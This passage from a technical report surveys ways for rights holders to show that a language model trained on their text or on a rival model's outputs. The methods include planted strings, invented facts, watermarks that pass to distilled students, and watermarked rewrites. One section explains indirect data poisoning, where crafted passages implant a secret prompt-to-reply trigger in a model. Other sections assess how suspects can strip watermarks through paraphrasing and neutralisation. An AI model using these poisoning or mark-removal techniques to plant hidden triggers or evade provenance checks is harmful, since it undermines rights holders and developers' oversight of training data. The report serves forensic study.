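Wu and Cao (2026) got a different result in *SLIM*. Their filter for repeated runs of 13 tokens flagged the invented facts, and so did a filter that compares documents by meaning. Different test settings probably explain the disagreement. Cui and colleagues planted only 25 documents in their filtering test, a tenth of the number their mark needed for a significant result. Hundreds of documents about one obscure pie form a cluster that a search by meaning can find.

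To test whether the mark survives later training, Cui and colleagues took OLMo-7B, an open model already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, and trained it further on 100 million tokens and 1,000 documents about the pie. The model's loss on the true statement was 5.4 standard deviations below its average loss on the false ones. After one pass of fine-tuning on trivia questions, the gap was still 4.6 standard deviations. When they then asked the model about the pie 100 times, it named the right attribute in 76.5% of answers on average.

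These conditions helped the mark survive. The documents made up about 0.5% of the added data and came at the very end of pretraining, and Banaei and colleagues found that traces of earlier documents fade. The trivia fine-tuning was also much lighter than the full process that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant.

Cui and colleagues report the accuracy as 15.8 standard deviations above chance, but asking the same question 100 times does not give 100 independent pieces of evidence. A model that has no information about the pie might answer "Argentina" every time because Argentina is a plausible origin for a meat pie, and it would have a one in 50 chance of matching the country that the publisher drew. The strength of the evidence comes from the four separate draws. If each list had 50 options, the chance that such a model's most frequent answers match all four is 1 in 50⁴, or one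 in 6.25 million.

An invented fact can break the second condition of the rank test more easily than a random string can. Somebody might find the page and repeat the story about the pie, and a model could learn it from the retelling. Cui and colleagues propose hiding the text from ordinary visitors, which reduces this risk. A product that searches the web could also fetch the page while answering. Its answer would then be evidence only of retrieval, which test pages planted for live search services are designed to detect.

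### Simulated evidence on paraphrasing

*SIGIL* (Weinberg, 2026) appears to answer the question that Cui and colleagues left open. The method plants rare words, made-up phrases, inverted word order, distinctive claims or unusual identifiers in computer code. Weinberg reports that its AUC falls only from 0.902 to 0.864 when the company paraphrases everything, and attributes the small drop to associations between topics that survive rewording.

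But Weinberg simulated all 36,000 trials, without training or querying any language model. For each imaginary model, a program drew 30 scores from a bell curve, and a formula moved the centre of the curve upwards if the model was labelled as trained on marked documents. Weinberg also assumed, without giving a source, that 31% of the marks survive complete paraphrasing. The AUC of 0.864 therefore results from these assumptions.

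The formula is also flawed because it adds a fixed amount for the size of the model and another for the type of mark, even when the data contains no marks. For a medium-sized model and an average type of mark, the simulation would produce an AUC of about 0.74 with nothing planted. Weinberg names tests on real models as the main future work, and until somebody runs them, *SIGIL* is no evidence that planted marks survive paraphrasing.

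### A secret that never appears in the data

A developer can stop a model from reciting a planted string by blocking answers that repeat the training data word for word. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues, 2026) avoids this block by testing for something that is never published. It adapts data taggants, a method for image classifiers that Bouaziz and colleagues introduced in 2025. In that method, the owner of an image collection plants crafted examples that teach a classifier to give a secret image a secret label, although the secret image is not in the collection.

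The version for text, which they call indirect data poisoning, works as follows:

1. The publisher draws a secret prompt of 256 random tokens and a secret reply of one to ten random tokens.
2. Using a language model of its own, it calculates how training on that prompt and reply would change the model's weights.
3. It searches for 64 other passages that would together push the weights in nearly the same direction. These passages share no phrases with the secret.
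4. It scatters the passages through its documents and publishes them.
5. Later, it gives the company's model the secret prompt and checks whether each token of the reply is among the 20 tokens that the model considers most likely to come next.

The error rate follows from the same reasoning as the rank test. A model that did not use the data has a list of 20 likely tokens, and the publisher drew its token at random from a vocabulary of 49,136, so the chance that the token is on the list is 20/49,136, or about one in 2,460. The chance that all the tokens in a five-token reply match is about 10⁻¹⁷.

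Bouaziz and colleagues trained models from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which the crafted passages made up 0.003%. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, four secrets with five-token replies gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁵. Planting the secrets directly and comparing losses gave about 10⁻¹⁵. At p-values this small, a false positive is much more likely to come from a leaked secret or a mistake in the test than from chance.

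Smaller models learned the secrets less well. In a test with five-token replies, all the reply tokens were among the top 20 predictions for the largest model, but only 80% were for a model with 360 million parameters and 20% for one with 135 million. Further training on a billion tokens of clean text did not change these figures. But that text came from the same source as the original training data, and Bouaziz and colleagues leave training on instructions or human feedback to future work.

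The crafted passages are gibberish, and Bouaziz and colleagues found that a developer can remove them with a classifier that scores text quality, or by discarding passages to which a language model assigns very low probability. Developers often use such filters anyway to improve their data. The publisher also has to know how the company's model divides text into tokens. When the company used a different tokeniser, an average of 59% of the reply tokens still ranked in the mid-sized model's top 20, but the exact calculation of the error rate no longer applied. The test also requires the model's list of most likely tokens, not just its text answers.

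### A person with only a few documents

These methods require planting more text than a blogger with five posts could, so they suit a publisher with a large archive. Random strings needed about 90 copies, and the Heritage Pie needed 256 documents. The crafted passages took up only 0.003% of the data, but in a training set of 10 billion tokens that is 300,000 tokens, or more than two long novels.

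Wu and Cao designed SLIM for such people. The owner picks one passage and splits it into an opening and a continuation. A language model then writes 16 to 64 versions, each with a reworded opening and a completely different continuation, and the owner publishes all of them. Because the openings mean nearly the same thing, a model trained on these versions learns that the opening can continue in many ways, and its answers to that opening vary more than usual.

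To detect this, the owner gives the model the opening 60 times and measures how similar the first three words of the answers are. The owner then repeats the test without the last three words of the opening, which should make the model behave normally. The score is a t-statistic that compares the two sets of similarities.

Wu and Cao fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, an open model, on a collection of 500,000 scientific abstracts that contained one marked passage. Training on 16 versions of the passage lowered the score by more than 40 compared with the original model, while unmarked passages hardly changed it. The table shows the change in score for three marked passages after further training. A fall of more than 40 counts as detection.

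| Later training | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −141 | −153 | −90 |
| Full fine-tuning on 200,000 more abstracts | −128 | −65 | −51 |
| LoRA fine-tuning on the same abstracts | −52 | −48 | −46 |
| Training on human feedback | −135 | −158 | −103 |

All three passages remained detectable, but after LoRA fine-tuning they were close to the threshold. The mark did not work in a one-billion-parameter version of the model, and it weakened gradually as the collection grew.

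The test overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the 1,770 pairs made from 60 answers as independent measurements, although each answer appears in 59 pairs. A t-statistic of −140 therefore can't be converted into a p-value. Wu and Cao instead set their thresholds by scoring unmarked passages. When they had no original model to compare with, they used 60 such passages and flagged any score more than two standard deviations from the average, which would falsely flag about 5% of unmarked passages. They tested only three marked passages this way, with 64 versions of each. This method also means the owner again has to find comparison texts that resemble the marked one.

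SLIM also requires the owner to publish more text than the phrase "one passage" suggests. Wu and Cao have in mind someone who contributes five to ten emails, but that person would have to publish at least 16 extra texts. They admit that a human reviewer might notice the odd versions, and rely on developers rarely reading their data.

The owner could replace the comparison texts with a random draw by preparing 100 passages, each with its own set of versions, publishing one set chosen at random, and ranking its score against the other 99. The false positive rate would then be at most 1%, and the test would take 120 queries per passage, or 12,000 in all.

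## Training on another model's watermarked outputs

AI companies can be rights holders too. A developer can send a rival's model thousands of questions and fine-tune its own model on the answers, which costs far less than building the same abilities from scratch. This is called distillation, and the model that writes the answers is the teacher, while the model that trains on them is the student. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes terms of use from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that restrict the practice. Some developers have publicly accused rivals of it.

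The teacher's owner has an advantage over a newspaper. Its own software chooses every word it sells, so it can watermark all of its text without planting anything extra. Some companies already do this, mainly so that people can identify AI-written text. Google has built the SynthID-Text watermark into its Gemini chatbots. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Claude models launched in the EU since 2 August 2026 mark their text from the first day, and Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (2026) reports that the mark appears when Claude makes "low-stakes" choices between words. Most people cannot test for it because the companies keep the detectors and keys to themselves, as Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*. This means only the teacher's owner, or an expert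 given the key, can run the tests below.

### How a green list marks text

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the simplest of these watermarks, the green list, in 2023. The teacher's software repeats three steps for every token:

1. It combines the last few tokens, such as "voted to", with a secret key and uses the result to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator picks a fixed share of the vocabulary, here a quarter, as the green list for this position. The same tokens and key always produce the same list.
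3. The software raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount, then draws the next token as usual.

Suppose the teacher is choosing between "close" (50%), "shut" (30%) and "expand" (20%), and only "shut" is green. Raising the score of green tokens by 3, a typical amount, multiplies the odds of a green token by about 20, so the probability of "shut" rises to about 90%. If the teacher were 99.9% sure of one word, the green list would hardly matter. The watermark therefore appears mostly where the teacher has a free choice of wording, and little in names, dates or fixed phrases.

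To test a text, the owner rebuilds the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. A text with no connection to the key should have about a quarter. The z-score gives the excess in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where G is the number of green tokens, T the number of tokens and γ the green share of the vocabulary. If 80 of 200 tokens are green, against 50 expected, z is 30 / 6.12, or about 4.9. An unmarked text would reach 80 about twice in a million tries.

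SynthID-Text instead uses a key and the preceding tokens to give every token in the vocabulary a series of random 0s and 1s. It draws several candidate tokens from the model's predictions and compares them in pairs, keeping a token with a 1 over one with a 0, until one is left. The tokens in watermarked text therefore have more 1s than chance would produce.

### How the mark passes to a student

A student model trained on a teacher model's watermarked answers learns some of the teacher's habits, including a slight preference for "shut" after "voted to". Alexandre Sablayrolles and colleagues introduced the term "radioactivity" for this effect in 2020, when they altered images so that any classifier trained on them would carry a detectable trace. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on watermarked text also leaves a detectable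 trace in language models.

The watermark leaves a much weaker trace in a student model than in the teacher's text. The green list after "voted to" is unrelated to the list after "agreed to", so the student can only pick up preferences for sequences that occurred in its training data. Detecting the trace therefore requires scoring many tokens. Suppose 25.5% of a student's choices are green instead of 25%. In 200 tokens, that is one extra green token, which could easily be chance. In 225,000 tokens, it is 1,125 extra against a standard deviation of 205, so z is about 5.5, and chance would produce such a result about once in 50 million tests.

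Detection also improves when the owner looks for the trace where it is likely to be. If the owner can obtain the student's token probabilities, it can use reading mode. It feeds the teacher's marked text through the student and checks at each position whether the student's predicted next token is on the green list. If the service returns only text, the owner has to prompt the student with questions from the teacher and score the answers, counting only tokens that follow sequences common in the teacher's marked text.

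The owner may also know which texts the student might have been trained on. If the suspect used an identifiable account, the owner may have kept everything the teacher wrote for it. Otherwise the owner has to generate new watermarked text of a similar kind and hope that it shares enough short sequences with the student's training data.

Sander and colleagues tried all four combinations. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-chat generate 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens. The watermark's green list held a quarter of the vocabulary and depended on the two preceding tokens. They then mixed marked and unmarked pairs in different proportions and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 for three passes over each mixture. The table shows how much of the fine-tuning data had to be marked to reach a given p-value.

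| | Token probabilities available | Text answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts known | 1% marked: p below 10⁻³⁰ | 1% marked: p below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Training texts unknown | 5% marked: p below 10⁻⁵ | About 10% marked: p below 10⁻⁵ |

The bottom row shows the realistic case for a suspect that hid its identity. The text-only test scored 600,000 tokens, filtered from about 1.5 million, and collecting that much text takes on the order of 10,000 queries. Partial knowledge of the student's training data helps the owner. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was marked and the student had used only one in a thousand of the texts in the owner's records, the p-value in reading mode was still around 10⁻⁶. Comparing losses on the same kind of records stopped working once the student had used fewer than about one in fifty of the texts.

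Each p-value averages the exponent over ten sets of test text, with only one student tested per setting, and separate runs can differ by an order of magnitude or two. Sander and colleagues do not present 5% as a general threshold, because the threshold depends on the watermark and on how the suspect trains. They also studied only fine-tuning. A few million marked tokens among the trillions used in pretraining would probably leave a much weaker trace.

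### Counting each sequence once

The random draw of the key determines the false positive rate, as it does with planted random strings. If a student's training had no connection with the key, each prediction has a one in four chance of being green. But the z-score also assumes that the predictions are independent, and this assumption easily fails in long tests.

Sander and colleagues give the example of a marked text that contains "The weather is nice" twice, where "nice" is green after "weather is". A model that was never trained on marked text will still predict "nice" the second time because it can copy it from the first sentence, so the owner would only be detecting the mark in its own test text. Similarly, if a marked question asks the student to repeat a sentence, the answer will contain many green tokens.

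The owner therefore scores each combination of preceding tokens and next token only once in the whole test, and skips any position where the same preceding tokens have already occurred in the prompt or earlier in the text.

A valid test should give p-values that average 0.5 for a student model trained only on unmarked answers. With both rules, the average was 0.46 in reading mode and 0.42 for text answers. Without the rule about earlier occurrences, it fell to 0.053 in reading mode and below 10⁻³⁰ for text answers. An expert who skipped that rule could tell a judge that an innocent company had almost certainly trained on watermarked outputs.

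These checks varied the key and the test text but used only one innocent student. A few dozen runs can reveal a gross error but cannot confirm a rate of one in 100,000, so the judge has to rely on the mathematics for that. Without a random key, a test can give a badly wrong p-value. An older approach replaces words with chosen synonyms and assumes that each synonym has a fixed frequency in ordinary writing. When Sander and colleagues ran its published code on 1,000 lines of unmarked text, the p-value was 9 × 10⁻¹³.

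The owner also has to show that it fixed the key before it tested the student. If it tried 1,000 keys and reported only the lowest p-value, that value would typically be near 0.001 even for a student that never trained on the watermarked outputs. The owner could prove when it fixed the key by registering a cryptographic commitment to it before the test, as with the invisible marks.

A sound positive result shows that the student trained on text carrying the teacher's watermark, but not that its developer queried the teacher. The developer may have collected the text by accident, since contractors paid to write training examples sometimes use chatbots, and people post watermarked answers online. This will happen to more developers as more companies watermark their text. A very small p-value doesn't rule out accidental collection, because it depends on how many tokens the owner scored as well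 as on how much watermarked text the student trained on.

### What ordinary training choices do to the trace

The trace is stronger when the student fits its training data more closely. When Sander and colleagues watermarked all the fine-tuning data and scored 10,000 predictions in reading mode, the p-value was about 10⁻²¹ after one pass over the data and about 10⁻³⁵ after four. Increasing the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) tenfold lowered the p-value from about 10⁻³² to about 10⁻⁵⁸.

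Lighter training weakens the trace. Q-LoRA, a form of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory, gave a p-value of 10⁻¹¹, compared with 10⁻³² for full fine-tuning. Many small developers would choose Q-LoRA for its low cost alone. *SERUM* (2026), which describes a watermark for image generators, reports a similar pattern. At a 1% false positive rate, the test's power was 77.1% after full fine-tuning of one generator on marked images and 52.3% after LoRA.

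The suspect can also try to weaken the trace by training the student again on clean data. Sander and colleagues took a student whose fine-tuning data was 10% watermarked and fine-tuned it a second time on conversations written by people. The p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to about 10⁻⁸, so the trace was much weaker but still very unlikely to be due to chance. They tried only one clean dataset and one length of training, so different data or longer training might weaken the trace further.

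The owner can also weaken the test by prompting the student with text unlike its training data. In another experiment, Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a student on watermarked continuations of English Wikipedia articles, then prompted it in several languages and scored 250,000 tokens in each. The p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English but only about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² in the other languages, because texts in different languages share few token sequences. An owner who does not know what the suspect collected can test several kinds of text and combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms. Four p-values of 0.01, each unconvincing alone, combine to about 0.00001. In the Wikipedia experiment, the combined p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰.

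The owner's most important choice is the window, the number of preceding tokens that determine each green list. With a window of one token, a text-only test of 30,000 tokens gave a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴. With two tokens it gave 10⁻¹⁰, and with four it gave 0.04, even though all the training data was marked. Shorter windows gave stronger evidence because short sequences recur often enough for the student to learn what follows them. That repetition also makes the green lists easier for a suspect to work out.

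### Removing the mark on purpose

Pan and colleagues tested three ways for a suspect to remove the watermark. They trained two small Llama models on 200,000 answers generated by a teacher model, GLM-4-9B, and watermarked with either a green list or SynthID-Text.

The first method, data laundering, simply rewords the watermarked answers with a paraphrasing model. The other two first estimate which words the watermark favours by comparing the student's predictions before and after it trains on the watermarked answers. This requires neither the key nor knowledge of which watermark the teacher uses. Targeted paraphrasing then rewords the answers while steering away from the favoured words. Neutralisation leaves the training data unchanged and steers the trained student away from those words each time it writes.

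The table gives results for the larger student, which has seven billion parameters. The p-values are medians for tests of 30,000 tokens of text generated by the student, with a window of one token. MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10, and the scores are averages over both watermarks and three window sizes.

| Student | p-value, green list | p-value, SynthID-Text | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
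| Before distillation | – | – | 2.64 |
| Trained on unmarked answers | 0.36 | 0.31 | – |
| Trained on marked answers | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 4.10 |
| Plain paraphrasing | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.015 | 3.16 |
| Targeted paraphrasing | 0.74 | 0.45 | 2.71 |
| Neutralisation | 0.012 | 0.044 | 4.02 |

Plain paraphrasing kept only about a third of the student's gain on MT-Bench and still left clear evidence of the green list. Targeted paraphrasing removed the evidence, but also nearly all of the gain. The paraphraser was a weaker writer than the teacher, and a suspect with a better paraphraser would lose less. In tests by Ertan and colleagues, for example, SAGE rewrites did not make the training data less useful.

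Neutralisation is the serious threat because it kept about 94% of the gain and took under four hours of preparation on eight processors, against more than 30 for paraphrasing. Pan and colleagues conclude that it removes the mark thoroughly, but their figures for the green list suggest otherwise. The p-value fell from 0.099 for 10,000 tokens to 0.034 for 20,000 and 0.012 for 30,000, as it would if a small, steady excess of green tokens remained. If the trend continued, the p-value would reach about 10⁻¹² at 300,000 tokens, and Sander and colleagues scored twice that many in their text-only tests. Scoring each sequence only once would slow this fall, because a student's answers contain a limited number of different token pairs.

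Neutralisation also changes only what the student writes and leaves the trace in its weights. Pan and colleagues tested only written answers. If a court ordered the suspect to hand over the model, or the suspect published its weights, the owner could run reading mode on the weights without the correction, and the mark should still be there.

The suspect hardly needs these methods when the window is longer. When two preceding tokens determined the green list, plain paraphrasing of the training answers left no detectable watermark in a million tokens of the student's writing, while a student trained on the original answers gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻²³. SynthID-Text with the same window left no detectable watermark in a student even without any removal. With three preceding tokens, neither watermark could be detected.

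Some of the p-values also suggest a calibration problem. In one setting, SynthID-Text gave each word the same random numbers regardless of what came before it. A student trained on unmarked answers then had a p-value of 0.97 on 1,000 tokens and 0.999 on 3,000, when valid p-values would average 0.5. Counting the same common words repeatedly would produce this drift. Here the drift raised the p-value, which favours the suspect, but with another key it could just as easily have lowered the p-value and favoured the accuser.

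A developer can unintentionally weaken the evidence by training a model on the outputs of several teachers. Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal numbers of answers from two teachers, one marked with a green list and the other with SynthID-Text. In tests of 10,000 tokens, the p-value for the green list rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹, and for SynthID-Text from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003. Two green lists with exactly opposite keys cancelled out completely, although no two companies would end up with opposite keys by chance. When the researchers added more teachers with random keys but kept the total amount of data the same, each mark became harder to find, while the student's ability stayed about the same.

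The study used one teacher, small students and a fixed amount of data, so the exact p-values will not carry over to commercial models. None of the removal methods raises the false positive rate, because a student that was never trained on text watermarked with the key has no bias toward that watermark to remove.

### Marks built to survive distillation

Two 2026 papers offer stronger marks for tracing distillation, though neither tests them against the methods of Pan and colleagues. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, start from a scheme by Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner called Gumbel-max. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate word a random number R between 0 and 1, and the teacher chooses the word with the highest value of

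R^(1/p)

where p is the probability the teacher gives the word. Suppose "close" has a probability of 0.6 and draws 0.5, while "shut" has a probability of 0.4 and draws 0.8. Their values are 0.31 and 0.57, so the teacher writes "shut". Averaged over all possible keys, each word still comes up exactly as often as the teacher's probabilities say, so the mark does not push the teacher towards worse words, as a green list does.

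The drawback is that the same question always gets the same answer. TextSeal therefore picks one of two keys at random for each token, using the second 10% of the time in most experiments. The detector adds up scores under both keys and gives more weight to positions where the teacher had several plausible next words. In 6,000 comparisons, human judges preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the unmarked one 620 times, and had no clear preference in the rest.

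Sander, Chang and colleagues tested whether a watermark passes to a student model. They had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solve 5,000 maths problems, kept between 1,991 and 2,408 good solutions for each watermark, and used them to fine-tune a three-billion-parameter student with LoRA. All the watermarks had a window of three tokens.

| Watermark | p-value in the student | Student's score on school maths problems |
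|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.5% |
| SynthID-Text | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 75.2% |
| Gumbel-max | 2 × 10⁻²⁵ | 78.8% |
| TextSeal | 2 × 10⁻³⁶ | 79.9% |

The student scored 64.5% before distillation. TextSeal's lead came partly from having more usable solutions to train on. When every watermark had the same amount of data, Gumbel-max left the stronger trace. The exact p-values are uncertain, because another analysis in the paper gives 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ for TextSeal in what the paper describes as the same set-up. The paper gives no p-value for the student trained on unmarked solutions, which would have been a useful check on the test.

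Pan and colleagues could not find SynthID-Text in a student with this window, even in a million tokens of its output. Sander, Chang and colleagues found it easily because they used reading mode on the solutions the student had trained on. The owner's access matters at least as much as the choice of watermark. An owner who has only text answers and does not know the training texts cannot expect to match TextSeal's p-values. The TextSeal distillation experiment did not include paraphrasing, a second round of training or neutralisation.

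Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, instead redesign the green list so that students learn it more easily. An ordinary green list raises every green word equally, including words that a student would hardly ever write. Their method consults a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown student, and changes each word's score in proportion to

q × (1 − L) for a green word, and −q × L for any other word

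where q is the proxy's probability for the word and L is its total probability for all green words. Suppose L is 0.6. A green word to which the proxy gives 50% gets +0.20, a green word at 1% gets only +0.004, and a word at 30% that isn't green gets −0.18. The teacher's changes thus fall on words that the student is likely to consider, where training on them will shift its habits most.

The detector takes many different contexts and measures g, the average probability that the student's next token is green. If the service returns only text, the owner asks for one token after each context and counts. The p-value is at most

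exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

where n is the number of contexts and γ is the green share, which they set to a half. If 51% of the tokens are green over 50,000 contexts, the p-value is at most e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.00005. The formula is cautious and usually overstates the true probability, which is the safe direction for an accusation. As with the z-score, it requires the contexts to end in different tokens.

Xu and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary green-list watermark on maths, conversation and programming tasks, using a teacher with seven billion parameters and students with three billion. On school maths problems, where the teacher was equally accurate with either watermark, the p-value was about 0.01 for their method and 0.09 for the green list. They then ran 100 trials with students trained on watermarked answers and 100 with students trained on unmarked ones. In the hardest version,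 with only text answers available and a student unlike the proxy, their method detected 55% of the students trained on watermarked answers and flagged none of the others, while the green list detected 24%. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, although the formula gives a firmer bound.

The improvement made the teacher less accurate. In those trials the teacher solved 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% under a weaker setting of the same mark. A company would not accept such a loss for all its customers, so Xu and colleagues expect it to mark only its answers to accounts it suspects of copying. The suspect would then train on a mix of marked and unmarked answers, and the evidence weakens as the marked share falls. Their method still outperformed the green list at most mixtures, but when the marked share was very small, neither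 left much of a trace.

It also kept its lead when the suspect fine-tuned every weight or used compressed forms of LoRA. Xu and colleagues did not test deliberate removal. Their design uses a two-token window, the length at which plain paraphrasing hid an ordinary green list in Pan and colleagues' experiments, and it has no obvious protection against paraphrasing.

A suspect might also use the teacher only to grade the student's answers. The student then learns from scores, so it has no watermarked text to train on. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a way to mark the scores so that the student gradually adopts a recognisable form of answer and way of solving problems. This mark was still detectable after further training, but targeted removal weakened it more than further training did.

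## Publishing watermarked rewrites of one's own texts

A newspaper can use the same technique on articles that its own journalists wrote. The publisher has a language model reword each article without changing the meaning, while watermarking software steers the choice of words, and publishes only the reworded version. A company that trains on this version also trains on the watermark. The mark runs through the wording of the whole article, so there is no odd string or invented story for a filter to remove. The method cannot protect articles that are already online.

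### Published and private versions

Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025), in *STAMP Your Content*, use the watermark to make several versions of a text that differ only by chance. The publisher has a model rewrite each article, say, six times, each time with a different secret key. It publishes one version and keeps five private. Later it feeds all six to the suspect's model and calculates, for each article,

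d = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions

where perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model that trained on the published versions should find them slightly easier to predict, so d should be negative on average. A paired t-test then gives the p-value.

Pairing matters because some articles are much harder to predict than others. Suppose d averages −0.2 over 1,000 articles, with a standard deviation of 2. The t-statistic is −0.2 / (2 / √1000), or about −3.2, which gives a p-value of 0.0008. If the test ignored the pairs and perplexity had a standard deviation of 5 across articles, the same gap would give a p-value of 0.19.

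Rastogi and colleagues rewrote four sets of 1,000 exam-style questions and mixed the published versions into 6.7 billion tokens of web text. Each question appeared once, and each set made up less than 0.001% of the data. They then used the mixture to further train Pythia 1B, a billion-parameter model already trained on other text. The table shows the p-values.

| Test | TriviaQA | ARC-C | MMLU | GSM8K |
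|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAMP | 0.00012 | 0.00028 | 0.0007 | 0.000007 |
| Rewrites without a watermark | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.0014 |
| Watermarked, but not paired | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| STAMP on a model that never trained on the questions | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.38 |

The watermark made the evidence between 18 and 212 times stronger, probably because it pushes the versions further apart in wording. The test still worked when the training data contained only 40% of a question set, and about 600 questions were enough for a p-value near 0.001. It also detected 500 scientific abstracts (p = 3 × 10⁻¹²) and 44 newsletter posts (p = 0.002) among 3.3 billion tokens of other text. In 30 tests on five models that had not trained on the rewrites, no p-value was below 0.12.

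The private versions match the published ones in author, subject and style, which avoids a problem that made the tests on unmarked text fail. A simple classifier using only word counts could hardly distinguish published from private versions (AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57), but it could usually distinguish the rewrites from the human originals (AUCs above 0.8 on four of five collections). The publisher's original drafts would therefore make a poor comparison set.

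A model could favour the published versions because it trained on other people's quotations of them, which repeat only the published wording. Rastogi and colleagues argue that publication cannot bias the test, since anything that follows from publishing an article affects all versions of it equally. Their argument holds for a summary on another site, which helps a model predict every version, but not for a quotation.

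They also drew one version at random for each whole question set, so the same key marked every published question in it. If a model happens to give higher probabilities to the words that this key favours, the bias affects every question, and the t-test treats it as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence. A publisher can avoid this by drawing the published version separately for each article, which the method allows. The p-value would then follow from the draws alone, as it does for planted random strings.

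### Choosing a rewrite without a key

*Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRA, a method that uses paraphrases without a watermark. A language model writes ten paraphrases of each text. A separate scoring model, which has not trained on any of them, gives each a Min-K%++ score, a refinement of Min-K% that accounts for the model's uncertainty at each token. The publisher releases a paraphrase whose score is close to the original's. Later, it divides the paraphrase's score by the original's on both the suspect's model and the scoring model. If the suspect trained on the paraphrases, the two ratios should differ.

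Shetty and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 5 billion tokens that included four marked collections, each making up at most about 0.003% of the total. Their test gave p-values from 2 × 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰. When they ran STAMP on the same kinds of text, the p-values were 0.01, 0.17, 0.0007 and 0.15, much weaker evidence than Rastogi and colleagues had found with a larger model and twice as many texts.

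But SPECTRA's p-values are also too low for models that had not trained on the paraphrases. For the Pythia model before it trained on them, the p-values were 0.02, 0.02, 0.59 and 0.003. For five other models that could not have trained on one of the collections, they were 0.08, 0.04, 0.003, 0.33 and 0.02. Six of these nine results are below 0.05, whereas a valid test would give such a result about one time in twenty. Shetty and colleagues accuse only at p-values below 10⁻⁴, which none of these models reached. That threshold is a sensible precaution, but because the p-values are too low, it doesn't mean that the test would falsely accuse only one company in 10,000.

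The cause is that the test has no random element like a secret key. It assumes that two models that never trained on the paraphrases will respond to them in the same proportion, but models differ. With three other scoring models, the p-value for the Pythia model that had not trained on the paraphrases rose from 0.003 to between 0.08 and 0.59, while the p-value for the one that had rose from 2 × 10⁻¹² to between 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3 × 10⁻⁵.

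### Looking for the mark itself

Other methods use the test that the owner of a teacher model would use, checking whether the suspect's model favours the words that the key favours. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to benchmarks, the question sets that researchers use to compare models. Training on the questions inflates a model's score, so benchmark writers also want to know who trained on them.

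They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite three benchmarks with a green-list watermark, using a different key for each. They then trained models with a billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens, inserting all the questions 0, 4, 8 or 16 times. They tested the models in reading mode. The table shows the p-values, with the rise in the model's benchmark score in brackets.

| Times inserted | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
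|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.001 (+4.3 points) | 0.06 (+3.1) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (+5.1) |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (+9.5) | 3 × 10⁻⁵ (+9.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+10.2) |
| 16 | below 10⁻¹² (+18.2) | below 10⁻¹² (+24.9) | below 10⁻¹² (+23.5) |

The test detects cheating on a benchmark once the cheating raises the score appreciably. A newspaper has no such score, and few developers would train on its articles eight times. When Rastogi and colleagues inserted two benchmarks four times each into 2 billion training tokens, using a weaker watermark, the green-list test gave p-values of 0.61 and 0.13, while STAMP gave extremely small ones.

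The best window for the green list also depends on the amount of text. Shorter windows left stronger evidence in the distillation experiments, but here a longer window did. With 16 insertions on ARC-Easy, a window of two tokens gave a p-value of about 10⁻³⁹, compared with 10⁻⁶ for a single fixed list for the whole text. The share of green predictions was 53% in both cases, but the test counts each sequence only once, which left 47,000 predictions to score with the two-token window and 5,000 with the fixed list. A rights holder with a small collection therefore needs the longer window, even though rewording destroys its watermark more easily.

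Both STAMP and reading mode require more than a commercial service usually returns. TRACE, introduced in *Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), needs only text answers. The publisher rewrites its collection with SynthID-Text and later sends the suspect's model questions or opening passages from the collection. It then scores only the positions in the answers where more than one word was probably plausible, since the others carry little of the watermark. A second model estimates the uncertainty at each position, and in the main experiments the test kept the 40,000 most uncertain of 100,000 tokens.

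Zhang, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three models, with three to seven billion parameters, on each of four collections of questions and answers. Every text carried the mark, and training made three passes over each collection. TRACE's p-values for the 12 combinations of model and collection ranged from 0.05 to 10⁻¹⁷², and 10 were below 10⁻⁸. A multiple-choice quiz like the one at the start of this report gave a p-value below 0.05 for only three of the 12. On longer scientific texts, where the model had to continue a passage, TRACE's p-value was 8 × 10⁻⁶. TRACE also worked when only half of the fine-tuning data carried the mark. After further training on 2.9 million unmarked examples, the p-value for one model rose from 10⁻⁹⁴ to 10⁻³⁶, which is still very strong evidence.

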